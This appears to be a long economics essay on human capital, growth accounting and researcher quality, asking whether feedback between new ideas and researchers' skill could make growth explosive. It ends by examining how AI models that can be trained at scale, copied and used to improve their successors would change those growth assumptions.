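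Suppose graduates work a total of 100 hours at $40 an hour, and other workers work a total of 100 hours at $20. Graduates then receive two-thirds of all wages. If graduates' hours rise to 102 and the others' fall to 98, total hours stay the same. Weighting each group's change by its share of wages gives 2% × 2/3 minus 2% × 1/3, or about 0.7%, which growth accountants record as growth in skill.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this method for the official American figures in *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). It sorts hours by workers' education, sex and age, which it uses to capture experience. It then weights the growth of each group's hours by the group's share of total wages, adds these up, and subtracts the growth of total hours. It calls the difference labour composition.

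Jorgenson, Ho and Samuels (2018), in *Educational Attainment and the Revival of US Economic Growth*, use similar methods for 1947 to 2014 and call the result labour quality. They find that rising education added substantially to labour quality from the start of the period. Until 1973, the entry of young workers and women had the opposite effect because both groups earned less than average. Labour quality grew faster after 1973 as the baby boomers gained experience. By 2014, almost a third of American workers had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with a modest share in 1947.

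The method depends heavily on wages reflecting productivity, as its treatment of women shows. If employers pay women less than their work is worth, measured skill falls when more women take jobs, even though nobody has become less productive.

| Period | Estimate | Growth of skill (% a year) | Points added to annual productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909–1957 | Denison | 0.9 | 0.68 |
| 1950–1993 | Charles Jones | 0.63 | 0.63 |
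| 1990–2000 | Bureau of Labor Statistics | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2000–2007 | Bureau of Labor Statistics | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2007–2019 | Bureau of Labor Statistics | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2019–2025 | Bureau of Labor Statistics | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2025 alone | Bureau of Labor Statistics | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The last column makes the estimates look further apart than they are. Denison and the Bureau multiply the growth of skill by labour's share of income or costs, so 0.5% more skill adds only 0.3 points. Charles Jones gives skill full credit because he assumes that firms install more capital when their workers become more productive, and he attributes the output from that extra capital to skill as well. The growth rates in the third column are easier to compare, and they suggest that skill grew by around half a percent a year in recent decades, somewhat more slowly than Denison found for the first half of the century.

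An estimate for a longer period is similar. *The Quantity and Quality of Schooling and U.S. Labor Productivity Growth (1870-2000)* concludes that more and better schooling probably caused 30 to 40% of the fivefold rise in American workers' productivity between 1870 and 1970. Productivity grew by 1.6% a year over that century, so schooling contributed between 0.5 and 0.6 percentage points a year.

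Jorgenson and colleagues also report that growth in capital and labour accounts for nearly 80% of American growth since 1947, leaving about 20% for productivity. Solow and Simon Kuznets had found roughly the reverse. The newer figures are weak evidence against the view that ideas drive growth, because much of the 80% is more people working and more machines for them to use. Charles Jones points out that traditional accounting credits machines with part of growth even when firms install them only because technology has improved. The split therefore doesn't show how much growth advances in ideas would have produced alone, or how much would have happened without them.

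### Why the contribution has not yet shrunk

For years, forecasters have expected skill to contribute less to economic growth. Jorgenson and colleagues argued that people entering the workforce would remain highly educated but no longer be more educated than those before them. They projected that labour quality would grow considerably more slowly in 2014–2024 than in 1990–2014. Jorgenson, Ho and Samuels (2019) repeated the warning in *Education Intensity and the Sources of, and Prospects for, U.S. Economic Growth*.

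Bosler, Daly and colleagues (2016) estimated in *The Outlook for U.S. Labor-Quality Growth* that labour quality had added about 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth over the previous 15 years, contrary to nearly all earlier projections. They expected labour-quality growth to slow to between 0.1 and 0.25% a year seven to ten years later, or roughly 2023 to 2026.

So far the official series shows no such decline. Labour composition grew by 0.6% in both 2024 and 2025, slightly above its average since 1987, and its contribution to productivity growth rose from 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. That rise is too small to call an acceleration, especially as the 2025 figure is preliminary.

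But the labour composition index can rise without anyone learning anything. It rose by 2.8% in 2020, when businesses laid off mostly less skilled workers, and fell by 0.8% the next year as the economy reopened. These swings had largely cancelled out by 2023, so they do not explain the recent average. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' rounded averages imply that labour composition grew by roughly 0.4 to 0.5% a year over 2020–2023.

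The same effect has also worked more slowly over a longer period. Labour quality grew in the twentieth century mainly because people got more schooling, but since 2002 it has grown mainly because less skilled people have made up a smaller share of the workforce. Jorgenson and colleagues show that employment rates among less educated Americans fell after 2000, dropped further in the recession of 2007–2009, and by 2015 had recovered less than those of highly educated Americans. Bosler and colleagues warned that labour quality could decline if less skilled people returned to work.

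The forecasters may therefore have been right about schooling and wrong about the index. Schooling is the part that matters for the quality of researchers. When a restaurant lays off its waiters, average skill in the workforce rises, but a laboratory's scientists get no better at research. So the steady 0.5% is weaker evidence of continuing improvement than it looks.

### Whether wages understate human capital

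Wages can misstate productivity for several reasons. Benjamin Jones (2014), in *The Human Capital Stock*, mentions employers' market power and paid hours that workers spend training instead of producing. (Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones are different economists.) Bils and Klenow's worry that able people stay in school longer also applies.

Benjamin Jones's main objection, by contrast, is that the standard method understates differences in human capital between countries. Economists usually convert all workers into unskilled equivalents, so a doctor who earns five times as much as an unskilled worker in the same country counts as five unskilled workers. By this method, a country near the top of the world income distribution has less than twice the human capital of one near the bottom, but 20 times the income per person. Physical and human capital together then explain only about 30% of income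 differences.

The usual method of comparing human capital between countries assumes that enough unskilled workers can fully replace skilled ones. Benjamin Jones thinks this is wrong because skilled people make unskilled people more productive. A hospital orderly accomplishes more alongside doctors, and a farmhand accomplishes more when an expert has chosen the seed and planned the irrigation. Unskilled workers are also scarcer in rich countries, which raises what each one adds. Their wages therefore include some of the benefit of other people's skill. Using those wages as the unit of measurement leaves that benefit out of the comparison, so the method gives only a lower bound on how much human capital differs between countries.

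How far it falls short depends on the elasticity of substitution, s. This is the percentage by which firms change their ratio of skilled to unskilled workers when the relative wage changes by 1%. A high s means that the two groups replace each other easily. Benjamin Jones's formula for comparing a rich country with a poor one is:

human capital ratio = (ratio of unskilled equivalents)^(s/(s−1)) × (ratio of unskilled workers)^(−1/(s−1))

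Suppose two countries have workforces of the same size, but the rich one has twice as many unskilled equivalents and half as many unskilled workers. If skilled and unskilled workers are perfect substitutes, the rich country has twice as much human capital. It has 3.2 times as much if the elasticity of substitution between them, s, is 4, and 32 times as much if s is 1.5. With a low enough elasticity, human capital can account for the entire income gap between rich and poor countries.

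Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri reach a similar conclusion by a different method in *Human Capital and the Wealth of Nations* (2014). In their model, people in richer countries stay in school longer and also acquire more skill in each year of schooling, so counting years of schooling, even weighted by a wage premium, misses much of the difference in human capital between countries.

Most estimates of s for American high-school and college workers are about 1.5, which would support Benjamin Jones's larger numbers. Bils, Kaymak and Wu (2022), in *Labor Substitutability among Schooling Groups*, argue that these estimates describe the short run. Over decades, firms can adopt technology that suits whichever workers have become plentiful, so it should become easier to substitute one group for the other.

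Their evidence comes from the worldwide expansion of schooling between 1960 and 2010, using data from 60 countries. Educated workers became much more common, but the extra pay for a year of schooling did not fall. If s were 1.5, educated workers must have become enormously more efficient relative to everyone else. Output would then have grown much faster than it did, unless something offset the gain. By their calculation, offsetting it would have required the best technology available to people without secondary schooling, about 40% of the population in the sample, to get 98% worse. It is hard to think of anything that could have caused this. If there was no such decline, s must be at least about 4.

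This greatly reduces the role of human capital. At 1.5, differences in workers' efficiency and in physical capital together explain 123% of the income gap between rich and poor countries. At 4, workers' efficiency explains about a fifth. Bils and colleagues find that better schools and technology that favours educated workers both contribute to that fifth, so not all of it is skill. Their argument seems stronger because it has to fit half a century of actual growth, but it still implies larger human capital differences than the usual method does.

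The dispute has limited bearing on the American series. The Bureau of Labor Statistics weights the growth of each group's hours by that group's current share of wages, rather than converting everyone into unskilled equivalents. It updates the weights every year, so they change when unskilled workers become scarce and their wages rise. If wages equal what workers add to output, this method is accurate even when the groups are poor substitutes.

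A different limitation of the Bureau's method is that it treats a 40-year-old woman with a degree in 2025 as having the same skill as one in 1990. If schools have improved, or if people learn more from better-taught parents and colleagues, accountants count the gain in the remainder they credit to productivity. The official series therefore cannot show whether the kind of improvement that a positive τ would produce has happened. Bils and Klenow looked for signs of large gains of this kind in young workers' earnings and found none. Half a percent a year may understate the growth of American skill, but there is little reason to think the true rate was several times higher.

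### Counting researchers and adjusting for their quality

Charles Jones's 2002 model allows skill to improve research, but Jones "artificially" set the quality weight θ to zero to hold researchers' quality constant in his data. He assumed this value rather than estimating it, so it is not evidence that skill has no effect on research.

He reasoned that people need a certain level of education to get a research job. Average schooling in the United States rose after 1950 largely because more people finished high school and went to college. Physicists in 1950 had already done both, so we can infer little about physicists from the rise in the average.

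This is a sensible argument against assuming that researchers improved as much as the workforce did, but it doesn't show that their quality stayed constant. Researchers may have improved because they had better teachers or trained for longer. Their average quality may also have fallen, because a much larger share of the workforce went into research. That share more than quadrupled in the five countries whose researchers he counted. If the most talented people were already doing research in 1950, the newcomers were probably less talented on average.

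Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) deal with part of this problem by using spending instead of a headcount. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, also the source of the figures for chips and crop yields, they divide research spending by the wage of skilled workers and call the result the effective number of researchers. As the OECD explains, this is the number of scientists a budget could employ if it paid for nothing else.

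If a laboratory spends $10 million a year and a typical skilled worker earns $100,000, the laboratory has 100 effective researchers by this measure. The count is the same whether it employs 100 typical people, employs 50 who earn twice as much because they are twice as productive, or employs 60 typical people and spends $4 million on equipment. If it expands by hiring weaker researchers at lower salaries, each counts as less than one. The measure therefore allows for differences in quality between researchers at a given time, provided their pay reflects those differences.

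Dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers does not capture an improvement that all skilled workers share. If everyone with a degree became twice as capable and earned twice as much, the laboratory would have to spend $20 million to employ the same people. Dividing by the new wage of $200,000 would still give 100 effective researchers. The improvement would show up as higher output per effective researcher, not as more research input.

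Bloom and colleagues found that research effort rose substantially in the industries, products and firms they examined, while output per effective researcher fell sharply.

Any general improvement in researchers would make this decline more striking, because it would have happened despite their greater ability. If quality improved by 0.63% a year over four decades, each researcher would have become about 29% more productive. For computer chips, the 18-fold increase in effective researchers would then become a 23-fold increase in quality-adjusted research. (This calculation is not in the paper and assumes θ = 1.) Ideas about chips would therefore have become harder to find somewhat faster than the published figures suggest.

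### Longer training and narrower expertise

More training could also be a sign that research has become more demanding. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Benjamin Jones (2008) argues that because people are born knowing almost nothing, they must learn existing knowledge before they can add to it, and this takes longer as knowledge accumulates. Researchers can spend more time learning, which leaves less of their lives for research, or they can learn a narrower field and rely on colleagues for the rest.

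Benjamin Jones uses the microprocessor as his example of the second choice. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did, according to a history Jones quotes.

To see whether inventors in general had changed, he used 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. He linked each inventor's patents by name and found birth dates for about 56,000 inventors through a public website. He measured inventors' age at their first patent, the number of inventors per patent, and how often solo inventors changed fields from one patent to the next.

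| Measure | Change over time |
|---|---|
| Age at first patent | Rises by 0.66 years per decade |
| Inventors per patent | Rises from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period |
| Chance that a solo inventor changes field | Falls by about 6% per decade |

Teams grew in all 36 of the technological fields he examined, and inventors changed fields less often in 34 of them. The trends are therefore unlikely to merely reflect a shift of patenting towards fields such as pharmaceuticals, where teams have always been large.

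The age figure needs more caution. The inventors whose birth dates he found were not a random sample, although adjusting for observable differences changed little. He also had to leave out anyone whose first recorded patent came before age 25 or after 35, since an older person's earlier patents might predate the data. The first patent is only a proxy for the end of training. But he found elsewhere that the time between an inventor's patents is short and has not increased, so a slower pace of invention is unlikely to explain the later start.

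Cheaper travel and communication could also have encouraged larger teams. To separate their effect from that of the burden of knowledge, Benjamin Jones compared patents from the same period. He estimated how much earlier knowledge each one drew on by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents that drew on more knowledge had larger teams, and solo inventors of such patents changed field less often. Cheap communication cannot easily explain why teams are larger in some fields than in others at the same date.

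Surprisingly, inventors in fields with a lot of accumulated knowledge hardly start any later than others. In 31 of the 36 fields, from furniture to organic chemistry, the average age at first patent is about 29. Average team size, by contrast, varies from 1.41 for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs.

Benjamin Jones explains this with a model in which people choose their field. If one field required much longer training and paid no better, fewer people would enter it. People move between fields until the expected rewards are equal. They are then willing to train for about the same time in each, so they learn a smaller share of a field that has more to know. Over time, however, the amount to know grows in every field and the market for inventions gets larger, so everyone trains for longer.

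Benjamin Jones (2010), in *Age and Great Invention*, finds that great inventors have not made up for a later start by becoming more productive beyond early middle age. They therefore do their important work within a shorter part of their lives. The later start does more harm if people have the most raw ability when they are young.

Some of the added schooling thus brings researchers to the frontier without making them better once they are there. If inventors have a productive career of 30 years and retire from invention at the same age as before, starting 0.66 years later each decade would reduce their lifetime output by 2.2% per decade, or about 0.2% a year. That would cancel about a third of an improvement of 0.63% a year. This rough calculation ignores any further loss from narrower expertise.

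Narrower expertise is harder to evaluate. Specializing is a sensible response to having more knowledge than one person can master, and three specialists may accomplish more together than three generalists. But if a chip now needs three inventors instead of one, output per researcher has fallen, even though each of them may know more than the lone inventor did.

In the idea production function, this loss can appear as lower researcher quality or as a higher β. Benjamin Jones shows that in the long run the burden of knowledge limits growth in the same way as ideas becoming harder to find. Estimates of β based on the falling productivity of researchers, such as Charles Jones's, already include the loss, so subtracting it from researchers' skill as well would count it twice.

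### How much difference quality could have made

Even if Charles Jones was wrong to hold researchers' quality constant, his estimate of the returns to research, γ, would change little. In his data for 1950 to 1993, the stock of ideas grew by 1.46% a year and the number of researchers by 4.83%. When the growth rate of ideas has no trend, γ equals the first rate divided by the second, which is 0.30.

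If researchers improved by 0.63% a year, as fast as the average worker did from extra schooling, and θ = 1, then research input grew by 5.46% a year and γ falls to 0.27. Neither Jones made this calculation, which the table repeats for other assumptions about quality. Denison's 0.9% is a high estimate, and 0.4% allows for the shorter careers described above. The case of falling quality is only illustrative.

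| Assumed growth of researcher quality (% a year) | θ | Growth of research input (% a year) | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 4.33 | 0.34 |
| 0 | any | 4.83 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 5.23 | 0.28 |
| 0.63 | 1 | 5.46 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 5.73 | 0.25 |
| 0.63 | 2 | 6.09 | 0.24 |

The match between 0.27 and the 0.268 from Charles Jones's constant growth path is a coincidence, because Jones attributes less growth to ideas and holds researchers' quality constant in his calculation.

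γ falls when quality rises because the same ideas then took more research input to produce. Hidden improvement among researchers would therefore mean that each unit of research has achieved less than economists thought.

The effect is small because the number of researchers grew so much. It rose about eightfold over those 43 years, while an improvement of 0.63% a year would have made each researcher only 31% more productive. Quality would account for about an eighth of the growth in research input, and for about 0.17 percentage points of annual growth in ideas.

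Uncertainty about how much research contributed to growth widens the range of possible values for γ much more than plausible assumptions about researcher quality do. Charles Jones compared his result with studies that treat research as an investment and estimate its return to society at 20 to 50% or higher. The United States spent 2 to 2.5% of its income on research, so in his units these returns imply that research added between 0.6 and 1.87 percentage points to annual growth. With research input growing by 5.46% a year, γ could be between 0.11 and 0.34.

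For the same reason, economists cannot estimate θ from this record. Doubling θ from 1 to 2 lowers γ by only 0.03, well within the uncertainty of the estimates. To measure how much researcher quality matters, they would need a period in which quality changed a great deal while the number of researchers did not. Since 1950, the number has grown greatly and quality has changed relatively little.

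## Whether new knowledge makes people better researchers

Good's argument requires that better researchers find more ideas and that those ideas make the researchers better still. The idea production function includes the first effect through the quality weight θ. But in most growth models, including those of Charles Jones, Arnold, Strulik and Prettner, discoveries make people richer without making them better at research.

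The strength of the second link is η, the percentage rise in human capital from a 1% rise in the stock of ideas. If η is 0.5, doubling the stock of ideas makes each person about 41% more productive.

### How strong the feedback would have to be

Suppose the number of researchers never changes and h is proportional to A^η. The idea production function then becomes:

change in A = constant × A^(θ × λ × η + 1 − β)

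This is Ord's equation again, so growth accelerates only if the exponent is above 1:

θ × λ × η > β

Dividing both sides by λ gives the same condition in terms of returns to research, γ:

θ × η > 1/γ

Each term describes one step in the effect of a 1% rise in the stock of ideas. Researchers' skill rises by η%, which raises effective research input by θ × η%. Some of the extra effort duplicates other work, so the flow of new ideas rises by only λ × θ × η%. Further percentage gains also become β% harder to achieve. Growth speeds up only if the gain from better researchers exceeds the added difficulty.

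A loop that fails this condition still amplifies discoveries. Suppose γ is 0.25 and θ and η are both 1. A 1% rise in the stock of ideas makes researchers 1% better, which eventually adds another 0.25% to the stock. That makes researchers 0.25% better and adds about 0.06%. The additions keep shrinking, and the total rise approaches 1.33%. With γ at 0.25, they would grow only if θ × η were above 4.

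If the number of researchers grows at rate n, a weak feedback loop raises the long-run growth rate of ideas from γ × n to γ × n / (1 − γ × θ × η), but growth remains steady.

### Models of skill and technology

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, studied how skill helps people use new technology. They noted that better-educated American farmers adopted productive innovations earlier, and argued that education helped them judge what they read in farm journals or heard from seed companies. (They conceded that part of the correlation might come from progressive, prosperous families who could afford more schooling.)

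In Nelson and Phelps's model, the best available technology improves at a constant rate that nobody in the model influences, and education determines how far actual practice lags behind it. If the best technology improves by 2% a year and more schooling cuts the lag from 20 years to 10, productivity ends up 22% higher but still grows by 2% a year. In a second version, education determines how quickly people close the gap, but it still doesn't change long-run growth. Growth cannot explode in either version because skill does not affect the best available technology. Nelson and Phelps also took the level of education as given, so new knowledge does not raise skill either.

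Becker, Murphy and Tamura (1994, first published in 1990), in *Human Capital, Fertility, and Economic Growth*, assume that the return on teaching rises, at least at first, with the skill people already have. Schools rely on skilled people more than other industries do, and students learn complicated mathematics more easily once they have mastered the basics. Parents have fewer children and teach each one more where skill is plentiful than where it is scarce, because their time is worth more and the return on teaching is higher.

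The economy therefore has two stable outcomes with a threshold between them. Just above the threshold, skill grows faster and faster, which Becker and colleagues compare to the economist Walt Rostow's "takeoff". If a war kills enough educated people, the economy can fall below the threshold and slide back to the poor outcome, whereas an economy that loses only its machines recovers.

The acceleration ends because Becker and colleagues assume that children's skill depends on their parents' skill raised to a power of at most 1. If the power is exactly 1, skill settles into steady growth at a rate limited by the hours parents have for teaching, and if it is below 1, skill levels off. They suggest that returns may eventually fall because additional knowledge becomes harder to absorb, which resembles Benjamin Jones's burden of knowledge. The feedback in their model runs from skill to skill, as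 in the earlier discussion of ζ and τ. The model has no separate stock of ideas that could make people more skilled.

In *Population, Technology, and Growth*, Galor and Weil (1997) link education and technology in both directions: technology improves faster when a generation is better educated, and faster improvement leads parents to educate their children more. They take the second link from the economist Theodore Schultz. Where farming methods stay the same for generations, children can learn what they need by watching their parents. When methods change quickly, that knowledge becomes less valuable, and the ability to evaluate new methods becomes more valuable. New technology also reduces the skill of people with a given education, because some of what they know becomes obsolete. Galor and Weil call this the erosion effect and assume that education reduces it.

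In Galor and Weil's model, progress is too slow for most of history to make schooling worthwhile. Population grows slowly, and a larger population produces more ideas, until progress is fast enough for parents to start educating their children. Education then speeds up progress, which in turn leads to more education. Galor and Weil want to explain changes like the one in England and Wales, where average schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–1805 to 9.1 years for those born about a century later.

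Growth still settles at a constant rate if the population is constant, because Galor and Weil assume that each further increase in growth adds less schooling and each further year of schooling adds less growth. Suppose an extra percentage point of growth leads parents to give their children one more year of schooling, and that year raises growth by half a point. The first point then leads to another half, a quarter and so on, for a total of two points. Galor and Weil justify the weakening of the parents' response only as economically plausible, so the model doesn't explain why the feedback between growth and schooling should be this weak. If the population keeps growing, education and the growth rate keep rising too.

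Parents in the model also respond to how fast technology is improving, regardless of its level. Once growth is steady, schooling is steady too, and further discoveries don't make anyone more skilled, so η is zero in the long run. Because ideas in the model never get harder to find (β is also zero), any lasting feedback from the level of knowledge to skill would make growth explosive.

Galor and Weil considered letting the return to education depend on the level of technology, in which case an economy would eventually take off even if its population never grew. They rejected this because it would require assuming that technology favoured skilled workers throughout history, whereas parts of the Industrial Revolution favoured unskilled ones.

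Galor (2024), in *Unified Growth Theory*, gives more attention to another feedback loop. For most of history, better technology fed more people, and more people produced more ideas. Ord cites Michael Kremer's finding that the growth rate rose over the last million years, roughly in proportion to population. This loop was therefore strong enough to accelerate growth, but it worked by increasing the number of potential inventors. According to Galor, it ended when the demand for skill led parents to have fewer children and invest more in each. Income per person could then rise much faster, because population growth no longer absorbed the gains. But in the United States, at least, income per person has since grown at a nearly constant rate.

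### An estimate from American data

Jones's figures for 1950 to 1993 allow a rough estimate of η, though Jones did not make one. Skill grew by 0.63% a year and the stock of ideas by 1.46%. If new ideas caused all of the growth in skill, η was 0.63/1.46, or 0.43. The true figure is probably lower, since governments also built schools and made attendance compulsory for reasons other than new ideas.

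If researchers improved as fast as other workers, the value of γ that fits these data is 0.27. With that value and θ at 1, growth explodes only if η is above 3.7, which means that doubling the stock of ideas would have to make each researcher 13 times as productive. The estimated η is 0.43, which implies a gain of 35%. A feedback loop this weak adds only about 13% to the long-run growth rate of ideas.

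Both numbers are uncertain. Jones's plausible range for γ runs from 0.05 to about one-third, which puts the threshold between 3 and 20. Years of schooling are also a poor measure of research ability because they leave out training at work, for which Jones could find no data, and any improvement in what schools teach, so researchers may have improved much faster than 0.63% a year.

But faster improvement would also raise the threshold, because it implies a lower γ. The table shows the same calculation for faster improvement, with θ still at 1.

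| Assumed growth of researcher quality (% a year) | η, if ideas caused all of it | γ | η needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.21 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 0.15 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 0.10 | 10.2 |

The shortfall is 3.3 in every row. Ideas grew at a roughly constant rate while the number of researchers grew by 4.8% a year. If improvement in researchers alone had been enough to sustain the growth of ideas at that rate, the additional researchers would have made it accelerate, and it did not. The loop therefore fails the condition however fast researchers improved, and for any values of θ and λ. This argument is much stronger than the estimate of 0.43 because it doesn't depend on measuring skill correctly.

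The argument depends on the number of researchers having actually grown. Jones considers a case in which the true research share rose only half as fast as the measured one, and even then the number of researchers grew by about 3% a year. Growth in ideas could also have accelerated unnoticed if the statistics left out a growing share of the improvement in products.

Less talented newcomers could also have hidden part of the feedback by holding down the average quality of researchers. But they could have hidden enough of it only if they were so weak that an eightfold increase in the number of researchers added nothing to total research input.

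### Why the link is weak in people

Knowledge makes most things cheaper relative to wages, but education only slightly so. Bils and Klenow cite evidence that students' and teachers' time makes up about 90% of its cost. If new ideas double everyone's productivity and wages, that time costs twice as much, because students give up twice the earnings and teachers could earn twice as much elsewhere. Only the remaining 10%, for things like buildings and books, becomes cheaper relative to wages. Measured in hours of work, a year of schooling then costs 95% of what it did before.

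In Bils and Klenow's model, higher productivity raises the cost and the benefit of schooling in the same proportion, so people choose the same amount of schooling whatever the level of technology. They study longer only if they expect faster growth. The model assumes that people don't enjoy school for its own sake. If they did, they would buy more of it as they got richer.

Bils and Klenow agree with Galor and Weil on this point, but their reason is that schooling responds to the growth rate. When growth is steady, each generation therefore has no reason to study longer than the last. The model of Grossman and colleagues is an exception, because machines keep getting cheaper, which keeps raising the reward for schooling.

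Even if discoveries did lead people to study more, they would soon run out of time. If each year of schooling raises productivity by 7%, as in Jones's work, making researchers 13 times as productive would take about 37 extra years of school. Explosive growth would require that many extra years each time the stock of ideas doubled. Between 1950 and 1993, the stock of ideas rose by 87%, while average schooling rose by about four years.

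Medicine has lengthened lives, but people spend much of the extra time in retirement. Jones reports that American life expectancy at birth rose from 68.1 years in 1950 to 76.5 in 1997, while men's average retirement age fell from 68.7 in 1950 to 63.7 in 1989. He therefore treats the time people have for learning and working as constant.

New knowledge could also raise η by making each hour of study more effective. A good textbook lets a student learn in months what took decades to discover, and this is probably the strongest way ideas improve people. But researchers also need to know more than they used to, so students use much of the time they save to learn the additional material.

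Discoveries have done little to change the brains children are born with. Better nutrition and healthcare help more children reach their potential, but once a child is well fed, another doubling of farming knowledge will not make that child a better scientist.

### Tools, writing, computers and test scores

Modern researchers can do things their predecessors could not, but only part of the resulting gain in output comes from human capital. A biologist with a gene sequencer can read in a day DNA that nobody could read in 1950. The part of the gain that the biologist would lose without the machine belongs to the stock of ideas and the equipment that embodies them, while whatever the biologist would keep, such as knowing which genes are worth reading, is human capital.

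By this test, most of the benefit of scientific instruments belongs to A. Counting it as researcher quality instead would not bring an explosion any closer. In Jones's equation, old ideas can both help research and make new ideas scarcer, and β measures the net effect. Moving the benefit of instruments from A to h raises η, but it also raises β, because the ideas left in A now help research less. Suppose θ and λ are 1, η is 0.43 and β is 3.7. If the benefit of instruments adds 1 to η, it also adds 1 to β, and the shortfall is still 3.3.

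Writing more plausibly improved people themselves. Literacy is a skill that gives people access to far more knowledge than they could pick up by watching others, as it did for Nelson and Phelps's farmers, who read journals. Writing also helps people work through problems too long to hold in memory. But most of this gain comes once, when people learn to read and write. Doubling the number of books gives literate people more to read without making them more literate, so the later gains come mainly from A.

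Computers are closer to instruments, since researchers lose most of the benefit when they switch them off. But the distinction between human capital (h) and technology (A) no longer holds if the computer is itself the researcher. Ord shows that research labour is then computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so a discovery that improves the software directly increases research input.

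Rising test scores are the best evidence that people themselves have improved. In the United States, average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. People take these tests without equipment, so any real gain in ability belongs to h. Years of schooling miss some of h. Bils and Klenow cite Eric Hanushek and Dennis Kimko, who found that countries with better mathematics and science scores grew faster than others with the same amount of schooling.

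None of this shows that discoveries caused the higher scores, or that people who do better on the tests are better at research to the same degree. Even if both were true, growth held steady in the decades when scores rose, while the number of researchers multiplied. If higher scores mean that researchers improved by 2% a year instead of 0.63%, η rises from 0.43 to 1.4, but the level needed for an explosion also rises, from 3.7 to 4.7.

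## Which of these assumptions AI would change

Human researchers improve slowly mainly because each one starts out knowing almost nothing and has one lifetime to learn. But a developer can keep a trained AI model indefinitely, run many copies of it and put them to work on its successor. Several of the assumptions behind steady growth, though not all, would therefore no longer hold.

| Assumption | Human researchers | AI researchers |
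|---|---|---|
| Time for learning | At most a lifetime | As much computing power as developers can afford |
| Survival of skill | Dies with its holder | Lasts as long as somebody keeps the files |
| Sharing of skill | Each person has to learn it | Every copy has it |
| Effect of new ideas on skill | Weak | Direct, if the ideas are about AI |
| Length of a generation | About 25 years | Months for a new model |
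| Difficulty of finding ideas | Rises | Rises |

### Training has no lifetime limit

The limit on study time restricts how fast skill can grow in Lucas's model and how long schooling can add to growth in Jones's. For an AI model, the equivalent of study is training, in which computers adjust the model's internal numbers to fit large amounts of data. Developers can do more of it by buying more chips. According to *Train once deploy many*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, developers commonly train the most advanced models on tens of thousands of chips, while a running copy needs only a few dozen.

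The limit is then money instead of time, but spending cannot rise indefinitely either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, annual spending would rise from about $40 billion to more than $10 trillion in four years, about a third of American economic output. In Jones's terms, this is a constant growth path rather than a balanced growth path.

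But AI training runs mostly on chips, which have improved rapidly for decades, whereas schooling uses mostly people's time, which gets more expensive as wages rise. Unlike schooling, training could therefore keep growing even if the share of income spent on it did not.

### A trained model can be kept and copied

People pass on skill only by teaching, and the evidence on inheritance across generations suggests that much of it is lost. Copying a model's weights loses nothing and needs no teacher. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that new copies can start with identical weights and share code and experiment logs without years of education. They also avoid most of Benjamin Jones's burden of knowledge, since a copy doesn't have to relearn what the original knows.

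But copying only prevents skill from being lost. For skill to grow, each model must also be better than the last. If a given percentage improvement gets harder as models get better (ζ below 1), growth still slows toward zero.

In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy in which permanence alone is not enough for explosive growth. Businesses generate data as they work, and AI trained on those data takes over more of the tasks. The data never wear out, and firms can duplicate a trained model at scale. Yet if the stock of machines is fixed, the share of tasks that people do falls more and more slowly. If it fell in inverse proportion to time, for instance, going from 10% to 1% would take nine times as long as reaching 10% did. Growth becomes explosive only when the economy can also accumulate machines.

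Identical copies may also make a poor research team. Trammell notes that copies of one model share its biases, and suggests that Einstein and Bohr together might have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred Einsteins. He expects developers to solve this eventually, because they can alter a neural network far more easily than a brain.

### One training run improves every copy

Making a million human researchers 10% better requires training a million people. If $1 billion of extra training makes an AI model 10% better, the cost is $1,000 per copy when a million copies are running and $100 when ten million are. Raising quality becomes a fixed cost because a trained model's skill is nonrival, like a design, although each copy still needs its own chips.

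Epoch AI expresses this as a formula:

output = constant × I × T^c

I is the computing power that runs the copies, and T is the computing power that went into training them. Doubling I doubles output, because twice as many copies are at work. The exponent c measures how much more each copy produces, per unit of computing power, when it has had more training. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If c is 1, doubling both I and T quadruples output. In Lucas's model without an external effect, doubling the number of people, the number of machines and the total hours of study only doubles output.

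This gives AI a source of increasing returns that doesn't depend on new ideas. Epoch AI illustrates it with an economy in which AI systems make chips and use a fixed share of them to train better systems. Each time the stock of chips doubles, the accumulated training roughly doubles too, which multiplies the stock's growth rate by 2^c and so makes growth explosive.

Among other simplifications, the illustration assumes that chips never wear out and that its inhabitants consume nothing. Epoch AI also expects that extra training can make up for less computing at run time only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, so the increasing returns would stop after some number of doublings. In research, running twice as many copies also does not produce twice as many discoveries if they duplicate each other's work. With c at 1 and the duplication parameter λ at 0.5, doubling both kinds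 of computing power quadruples research effort but only doubles the flow of new ideas, so returns are no longer increasing.

### New ideas can improve the researchers directly

A better crop or engine leaves human researchers about as good at research as before, whereas AI research produces ways of making AI researchers. If a discovery makes the software 1% more efficient, the same chips can do the work of 1% more researchers. The combined feedback θ × η is then 1 by definition, and the loop condition becomes γ > 1. Jones's γ of about one-third for the American economy would fall well short of this. Computer chips would meet it, since a β of 0.2 and a λ of 1 give a γ of 5.

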